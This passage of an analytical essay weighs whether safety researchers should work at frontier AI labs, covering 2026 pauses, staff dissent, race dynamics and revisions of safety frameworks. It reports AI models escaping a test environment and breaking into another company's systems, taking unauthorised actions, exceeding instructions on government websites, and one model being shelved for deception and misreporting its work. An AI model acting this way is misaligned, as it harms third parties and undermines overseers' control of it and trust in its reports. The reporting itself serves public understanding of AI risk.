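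Some people in the industry credited the staff with the pauses. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story." A week later, Nolan wrote that the companies had acted partly in response to the letter. Neither cited an executive who confirmed this.

The evidence that the incidents caused the pauses is much stronger. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI disclosed this about a week before the staff statement appeared. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the breach prompted OpenAI's pause. Anthropic attributed its own pause to two incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

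The companies' choice of what to pause also suggests that the incidents led to the pauses. Both halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, after identifying their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Outside experts cited by Fortune (2026) said the breach may have met the definition of "critical", the highest level of risk in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI would have had good reason to stop even if no employees had signed anything.

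The incidents had also prompted the letter, as Nolan notes. Since the letter and the pauses had the same cause, their order is weak evidence that one led to the other. Staff pressure may have lengthened the pauses, or made them easier to defend to investors, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The pauses were also brief and partial. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Some of the new safeguards should last longer. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also been moving product engineers, about 150 in all,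 to security work since April, well before the letter. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the pauses as a first step but objected that they were ad hoc and that nobody could verify or predict them.

OpenAI paused again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to need more pauses. Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technology experts at the time but mentions none from staff.

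### The release of Astra 6.1

Three days after the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what it was authorised to do and one of how it reported what it had done.

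Researchers raised concerns about a new model during internal testing and OpenAI then scrapped its launch, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The link to staff is fairly direct, and the researchers acted through their ordinary work. OpenAI had a standard, its staff measured the model against it, and a senior person was willing to defend the result in public. This is the best evidence from 2026 that safety staff can change an important commercial decision. It suggests that a researcher whose tests feed into release decisions may have more influence than one who only signs letters.

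There are reasons not to read too much into the cancellation. After a summer of incidents and two pauses, OpenAI would have found it very hard to justify releasing a model that was more deceptive than the last one. It also had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other new models the week before. A harder test would be a lab that had nothing else to sell and whose rival had just moved ahead.

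The decision did not reassure everyone. Eight weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

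Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, so readers cannot tell how common these views are among thousands of employees. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so employees could persuade a company to hold back a release without removing the risks of internal use.

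### Speaking out while employed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the two Anthropic team leaders who publicly backed much of Jacob Coxon's resignation statement, seem to have suffered no harm for doing so, and there has been no public report of a penalty for either man. Later in September, Hubinger wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. Mills still called him the company's alignment lead in late November.

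Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which reprints parts of a CNN report, describes dozens of people in the industry publicly supporting Coxon. Hours before the resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of surviving.

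Anthropic had little reason to punish any of this. Hubinger had also written that he believed the company was "trying its best" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and he quoted an essay by Amodei in his later warning. Marks made clear that he was not speaking for the company. Neither man tried to block a particular launch. Their experience shows that safety staff at Anthropic can say alarming things about AI in general, but it is weaker evidence about how the company would treat someone who campaigned against its next model.

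Such statements may have helped in other ways. CNN reported that much of the pressure on AI companies and governments was coming from staff. It also reported that Altman and Elon Musk had agreed to Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside the companies. Because an executive made that proposal, the employees can at most have made it harder for rivals to refuse.

### Leaders who listened and did not act

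Some former employees describe a more frustrating experience. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York magazine's interviews, published on 5 October, with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who tried to change OpenAI from within before leaving in 2024, recalled that leaders were very good at hearing everyone out and agreeing with them, but then did practically nothing. Coxon said that at Anthropic one could tell people they were about to push the world towards destruction, as long as everyone stayed polite, and then end the video call.

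Lack of time is another obstacle. David Robinson, who handled the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier model releases, wrote in The Atlantic that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one launch to the next that they had very little time to think about fundamental changes. Staff this busy may never get as far as proposing a change to managers.

People who have resigned are a biased sample, since those who get what they ask for are more likely to stay, and their successes may never become public. Kokotajlo's account is also about OpenAI before the incidents of 2026. But it describes a failure that is hard to recognise from inside. Employees whose managers listen at length and with sympathy may feel influential for years, while those who are ignored soon realise they have little influence. Employees who feel influential can only find out whether they are by checking whether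 their arguments changed any decisions.

### Dismissals after dissent

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He later said OpenAI had told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. The company accused him of leaking information and denied that raising concerns with the board had led to his firing.

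The same month, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted the workplace, while the organisers said some of those fired had not taken part. Curi thinks OpenAI's three dismissals in October 2026 were also connected to dissent.

The companies cited conduct in all three cases, and outsiders cannot tell how much the employees' opinions counted. By the companies' accounts, nobody lost a job just for signing a letter or predicting a catastrophe. The risk of dismissal seems to begin when dissent involves confidential documents or disruption. This seriously limits safety staff, who can voice their fears much more safely than they can publish the evidence behind them. Their most persuasive evidence, such as test results and incident records, is often confidential.

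### When voice has worked

The number of staff who take part only partly explains whether they succeed. About 5 percent of Google's staff were enough to end its drone contract in 2018, but about the same share of DeepMind's staff failed to win their demand in 2024. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision in days. Over 1,300 people across the industry, including chief executives, have not obtained a way to slow AI down, which no single employer could have given them. Staff have done best when a company could meet the demand alone and refusing would have hurt it more than agreeing.

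Seniority also helps staff change what a company does. In September 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. By late November OpenAI had published his proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. The proposal is not binding, but a chief scientist can turn a worry into a company position within a few months. Most safety researchers would need to persuade someone like him first.

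Scarce skills give employees bargaining power, though perhaps not for long. Even enormous pay often fails to keep the most sought-after researchers, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). But Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that other technology workers have already lost much of the leverage they had a few years ago, partly because of AI. AI staff told CNN that they expect the same to happen to them as models learn to do their work. If they are right, researchers who stay quiet now to save their influence for a crisis are taking a risk, because the company may no longer need them by then.

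OpenAI's staff got what they wanted in 2023 because they credibly threatened to leave. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no such threat. Thomas expects that many of his colleagues would also give up their equity for a slightly better chance of survival, which suggests that staff have more bargaining power than they have used. Safety staff have less of that power than the researchers who build the models, so a threat over safety would need those researchers' support.

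## Whether it helps to keep a careful company at the front

A researcher whose objections never reach the chief executive may still do good by helping the company succeed, if it handles a dangerous technology better than its rivals would. On this view, a careful company does more good if it leads, so anything that strengthens it counts as safety work, which can include building more powerful models. Holden Karnofsky told Wiblin that some people already do capabilities work for safety reasons.

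### What has to be true

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the summer of 2026, writes that the company's founders started from the premise that the world would be better off if the people developing artificial general intelligence understood its risks deeply and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. Dario Amodei also argues that such a company can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top".

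Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, challenged that record in October 2026. His charges included $500 billion in deals for computing power and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place." In reply, Amodei listed the biological safeguards and other costly decisions, such as supporting California's safety law, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

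The argument has three steps. The first is that someone will build very powerful AI anyway. This justifies taking part only if a worldwide halt is unlikely and the careful company's withdrawal would not make one much more likely.

The next step in the argument is that a leading company has advantages a follower lacks: rivals copy its practices, it has the models most worth studying, and people believe its warnings. These benefits have to outweigh what the company adds to race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead.

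Finally, this company has to be more careful than its rivals, and it has to stay that way when doing so would mean losing the lead. The labs' history of revising their commitments gives some reason to doubt that it would.

Some invented numbers show how the steps interact. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company reaches superintelligence first and 14 percent if the careful one does, and that the careful one has a one in three chance of winning. Its presence then lowers the overall risk from 20 to 18 percent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and the hurry adds more than two points to the risk whoever wins, the world would be safer without the company. An increase this small can outweigh the six-point benefit of the company's carefulness because that benefit comes only if it wins. Suppose its example also makes the careless companies safer, cutting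 their risk from 20 to 16 percent. The overall risk before any hurry falls to about 15 percent, and the hurry would have to add nearly five points before the company did net harm. Much therefore depends on whether rivals copy it.

### The world with and without Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risk. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more, thought no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

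Carlsmith still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. Frontier companies can do some useful things that others can't, or can't do as well, such as studying the most advanced models, publishing evidence of frightening behaviour and backing regulation with the authority of a developer. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He thought their value outweighed the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

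Carlsmith attached two cautions to this comparison. First, anyone making it must consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing otherwise, since some might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful. Second, he was wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. This second caution weakens the case considerably, because stopping might be the most valuable thing a careful leader could do. Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

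Karnofsky asked Wiblin to imagine that everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but thought losing the people worried about the danger would do more harm than the delay would do good.

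This dispute stems from a disagreement about what kind of race the companies are in. Many people see a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slowed down, but each gains by going fast whatever the others do. Karnofsky agrees that racing would be wrong in that situation, much as littering is, but denies that AI companies are in it. He said that too many of them do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and that if Anthropic withdrew they would celebrate and find recruiting easier. Carlsmith likewise thought that some developers would race ahead whatever anyone else did, and that setting them an example of restraint would therefore achieve nothing.

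This description fitted 2025 better than it fits 2026. The blogger Trent (2026), who regards the warnings as marketing, reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower progress in capabilities, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Some of those running the rival labs now share Karnofsky's worry, and if everyone who shares it left, the slowdown would probably not be slight.

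In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) is more sceptical and advises ignoring what the labs say about risk, because they kept releasing stronger models after agreeing to slow down. But companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same even if their leaders sincerely wanted everyone to stop, so the labs' conduct so far doesn't show whether they are sincere. An offer of a mutual slowdown that outsiders could verify would be better evidence.

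### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the best available test of whether rivals copy a careful company. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei's theory predicts this order.

But other people were also urging companies to adopt such policies. The evaluators at METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and were recommending it to developers generally. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta published its first framework, and xAI a draft, that February. Most of the growth in the number of frameworks came after the Seoul summit.

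CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That seems right for the first few months. The idea needed a frontier lab willing to try it, and OpenAI released a version within three months. Anthropic's example explains much less about the companies that waited until governments asked. Governments can also influence companies that have no wish to imitate Anthropic. On 29 September 2026, the White House published voluntary safety commitments that six American companies signed, including Meta and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

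When Anthropic published its framework, its best model, Claude 2, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. The industry's most widely copied safety practice therefore came from a company that was behind. Anthropic had to be close enough for its rivals to take it seriously, which is a much weaker requirement than being first. Amodei's claim that the race to the top works far better from the frontier may still be true of influence over lawmakers and customers.

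A company also only needs to be near the frontier, not ahead of it, to study dangerous models. Whether being ahead helps a company warn others is harder to judge. Carlsmith thought Anthropic's technical judgements might carry unusual weight because of its position, and concluded that it should choose carefully when to raise the alarm. People may therefore be more likely to believe a leading company's warnings, but the company may also be slower to give them.

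### Spending a lead

One version of the argument does require being first. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many AI safety researchers read, sets it out in *Against SURA* (2026). His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause lasting decades. Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on one. The careful companies get as far ahead as they can, then pause together on the brink of superintelligence for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts. They spend the pause on alignment research, using the very capable AI they have just built. Just before the careless company overtakes them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

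Alexander calls this plan dangerous but says it is hard to think of a better one for those circumstances. He opposes a view he calls "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which holds that careful companies must stop and their worried employees must quit, even if they expect everyone else to carry on. He thinks its supporters would give up Plan C for at most a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A.

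Plan C would help little without a substantial lead. Alexander gives examples of six-month and two-month leads, but CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month. If Anthropic pauses alone, it has until OpenAI or Google catches up, but if both join, the pause can last until the next company catches up, which could take much longer. A careful company that wants time for alignment research therefore needs rivals it can trust, and a larger lead only partly makes up for not having them.

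Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company stop its capabilities research on terms it sets itself, move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company would lose part of its lead, but it would test whether rivals are willing to stop. Irving doubts that an advance promise to pause if others do would be easier to obtain, because the company would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

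In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that the world should prepare for failure. He considers this Alexander's strongest point, but he doesn't think it means that any particular person should stay. The world would be badly placed for Plan C if every careful developer vanished, but a few more resignations could help both plans by making the danger harder to ignore.

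### A claim every lab can make

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Five years later, some of OpenAI's staff, who had come to distrust the company, left to start Anthropic. Both times, people who feared the leading company responded by creating another competitor.

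Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He finds Plan C practically identical to the nationalist case for an American sprint to powerful AI. Supporters of both say that the technology is dangerous and they are the good side, so they should hurry. Alexander himself distinguishes good arguments, which tend to favour people who are right, from violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin uses this distinction against him, arguing that racing because one trusts oneself is like violence in this respect, since the trust feels the same whether or not it is justified.

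Alexander replied that he too prefers bargains that benefit everyone. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on a pause. His reply shows that he does not favour racing for its own sake, but it doesn't help an employee decide whether their employer is one of the careful companies.

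Only one lab can be the most careful, and outsiders can look for differences among them. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary, observable ways. Other differences narrowed during 2026, when OpenAI twice paused some of its training and cancelled the release of a model that proved too deceptive. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of what OpenAI was like then has reason to compare the two again.

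In his October appeal to lab staff, Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues that neither America nor China, and none of the AI companies, is prepared to build AI safely, so being the best of them is not good enough. He therefore rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it must beat the others because only it will use the technology morally. He grants that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. He is also recruiting researchers for a nonprofit he runs, which builds its own AI.

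Carlsmith agreed with most of Bengio's assessment of the companies and went to work for one anyway. If nobody can stop the race, it matters which of several inadequate developers is ahead, but Bengio believes people can stop it. They disagree much more about whether someone will build the technology regardless than about how safe the labs are.

Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the labs, does not claim to know whether it is moral to build something so dangerous because one can do it more safely than the competition. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that a company that does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Employees can apply this argument by checking whether their company is working hard for an agreement or a law that would remove its own reason to race.

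### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere, and his criticism depends on their sincerity. If staff believe their company will do more good than its rivals, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. While he worked there, he grew disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

In his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, as desirable. The company has moved far from Amodei's early podcast remark, quoted by rahulxyz, that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations.

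Zarkesh believes the same reasoning distorts how staff see their rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it does not trust others to lead, so the more charitably it views OpenAI, the weaker its own case for racing becomes. This gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals. Its employees also have a personal incentive, because people who took the job to do good find it very painful to think they may have done harm. Zarkesh says he did not see how far this had affected his own thinking until he left.

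OpenAI recently decided to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh saw the decision as an act of good faith that could help rivals agree on a common speed limit. Amodei gave it one sentence in an essay, which Zarkesh found very dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on his letter. Zarkesh wrote that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you wanted to influence. If he is right, Anthropic's distrust weakens the main benefit its strategy is supposed to bring.

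He admits that OpenAI may have proposed this measure because limits based on it would suit OpenAI, so some suspicion of a rival's safety moves is reasonable. The bias he describes can also affect people who leave, since someone who has given up a job at Anthropic has a reason to believe the job was harmful.

Anthropic's conduct also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the letter. Zarkesh himself gives the company a lot of credit for admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. At the start of December Amodei published an essay announcing further voluntary steps. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that sees staying ahead as altruism can evidently still make some sacrifices,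 though none has yet required Anthropic to give up its place among the leaders.

Zarkesh finds it hard to justify Anthropic's overall effect on the world. He thinks the company sped up the race, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who train their models on the output of more advanced ones. He still thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good if it stops relying on a pessimistic view of everyone else. He urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company, but does not ask them to close it or resign.

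### Too many safety researchers in one place

If safety-focused researchers all agree on which company is the most careful, many of them will end up working there. Carlsmith listed the likely drawbacks. People who work together start to think alike, and others in the field become reluctant to criticise a company that employs their friends or might employ them. Some researchers would do more good elsewhere. And if Anthropic fails or changes character, a large part of the field fails with it.

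Estimates of how concentrated the field is differ. By McAleese's narrow count, Anthropic employs nearly half of the technical safety researchers at the three leading labs, but only about 7 percent of those worldwide. By Olson's broader count, OpenAI employs more than half of the safety staff at four labs. Neither estimate accounts for seniority, and Anthropic has attracted several of the field's best-known figures, including Jan Leike, Karnofsky and Carlsmith himself.

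Concentrating safety researchers at a careful company has some benefits. They gain colleagues who work on the same problems, and Alexander's Plan C calls for the strongest possible alignment teams at whichever careful companies are ahead. Buck Shlegeris's essay on ten people inside a careless company supports the opposite approach, because a safety researcher adds most where there are hardly any others. Which approach is right depends on which company will be in the lead when the danger is greatest. Nobody knows that, which is a reason to spread researchers out.

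Carlsmith took the concern seriously but joined Anthropic anyway, because he thought it was a notably better place to do the work he wanted to do. He also saw that concentration complicates his comparison of the world with and without the company, since its safety staff would probably do some of the same good elsewhere.

### A good job at a harmful company

Someone who concludes that Anthropic does more harm than good might still be right to work there. Carlsmith assumes by default that employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But one person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm. He said he knew several people working on safety at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be doing net harm, and he believed their work was useful and morally permissible. He thought the same of Hubinger and Ethan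 Perez, both safety researchers at Anthropic.

His support for this view is mostly intuition about people he knows and respects, and he says that anyone reasoning this way must allow for bias. The reasoning is also easy to abuse, since almost everyone at a harmful company can think of something good about their job. A useful check is whether the work would still reduce the danger if a different lab took the lead. Published research on detecting deception in models would pass, because any developer can use it, and so would evidence that persuades a government to act.

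Work that mainly makes Claude more capable or more profitable fails this check. Its value to safety assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, that its position brings real influence, and that those gains outweigh the harm of faster AI development. If all three assumptions are wrong, a safety researcher may still have done something useful, but an engineer who trained stronger models to keep Anthropic ahead has not.

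## Whether safety commitments survive competition

A careful company in the lead does little good if it stops being careful when a rival is about to overtake it. Theorists have modelled this competitive pressure for more than a decade. Since 2023 the labs have made, kept and changed enough public promises to compare the theory with what happened.

### A model of the race

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

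A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, meaning how much each team minds losing. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

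Suppose two teams, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team drops to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.9 to that team and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance is worth 0.009. The drop also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

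Neither team gains from further safety cuts once both reach a safety level of 0.5. At that point, an extra percentage point in the chance of winning adds 0.005 to a team's expected payoff, and the safety cut needed to get it subtracts the same amount. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had agreed to complete safety and kept to it, each would still have won half the time and its expected payoff would have been 0.5, but either could have gained by breaking the agreement.

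The general formula for this case is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety (*s*) rises when ability matters more (μ), and falls when teams mind losing more (their enmity, *e*) or when there are more teams (*n*). Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, and having five teams raises it to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it from 50 percent to zero.

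The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader takes just enough precautions to stay ahead, and its safety level is the gap divided by *e*. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

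| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is better for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and μ. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

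Enmity is the term that people can most easily change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A company convinced that only it can be trusted with the technology has high enmity. In these terms, Shaya Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic's pessimism towards its rivals is that the company is raising its own enmity.

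### What the model leaves out

The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, all teams have the same enmity and dislike of disaster, so it cannot represent one company that is more careful than the rest, which is the case that matters most to someone working at Anthropic. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team picks its safety level once. Real labs release models every few months, learn from accidents, and answer to customers, governments and their own staff.

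Dario Amodei thinks competition also encourages responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few did so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. The model leaves out this competition for talent. However, Amodei is describing his own company's success, and companies interested in a practice may still not adopt it if it slows them down.

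Later work models a longer race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams advance over many rounds, and unsafe teams move faster while safe ones spend resources on precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hurt both. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

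That last finding is the opposite of the 2013 model's result, in which ignorance was safest. In that model, each team chooses its safety level once. News that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to cut safety, while news that the rival is far behind lets it take more precautions. The results probably differ because firms that have agreed to go slowly need to see each other doing so. The finding about risk also matters to safety researchers. If firms race because they think the danger is low, convincing evidence of danger could slow them even if the competitors stay the same.

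There is a little experimental evidence that falling behind makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on their opponent's behaviour, their position in the race and how the first round went. But the race was short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and these findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned.

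Racing can also reduce safety without anyone deciding to take a risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses Carlsmith's simple picture, in which AI is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and capability restraint, meaning deliberately slowing or halting the development of more powerful AI, keeps systems within it. A race weakens restraint, leaves less time to study each generation of models, and draws people and computing power away from safety research, so a safety team could work as hard as before and still fall behind.

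### The record since 2023

Anthropic's safety framework is the best case to study because it has the longest history. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the earlier pledge. The table compares the revisions with other labs' promises and practices, including some that became stricter. In the table, ASL-3 is Anthropic's term for the safeguards it applies to models that might help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons.

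| Date | Promise or practice | What followed | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0: "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Eight revisions by July 2026 | The policy is "a living document" |
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o before launch | The Washington Post reports that staff had to fit the tests into about a week | OpenAI said it had not cut corners |
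| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0: new danger thresholds | The longest gap between full assessments grows from three months to six | More frequent tests would have been less thorough |
| March 2025 | Google had promised to publish safety information on major models | Gemini 2.5 Pro comes out without a safety report, which follows about three weeks later | The release was "experimental" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and divides the one for AI research | To clarify when models need more than ASL-3 |
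| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | OpenAI attaches four conditions to any such change | Rivals can change the overall level of risk |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 | No separate safety report | It was not a frontier model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI tests new models | The Financial Times reports that testers now get days, where they once had months | Automated tests had made the work more efficient |
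| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covers some insiders | Rules should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", the policy's general principle |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic had promised ASL-3 safeguards for dangerous models | It applies them to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | The safety report appears in August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
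| September 2025 | Google DeepMind revises its framework | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation and more on misalignment | To cover new risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | One company cannot control the overall risk |
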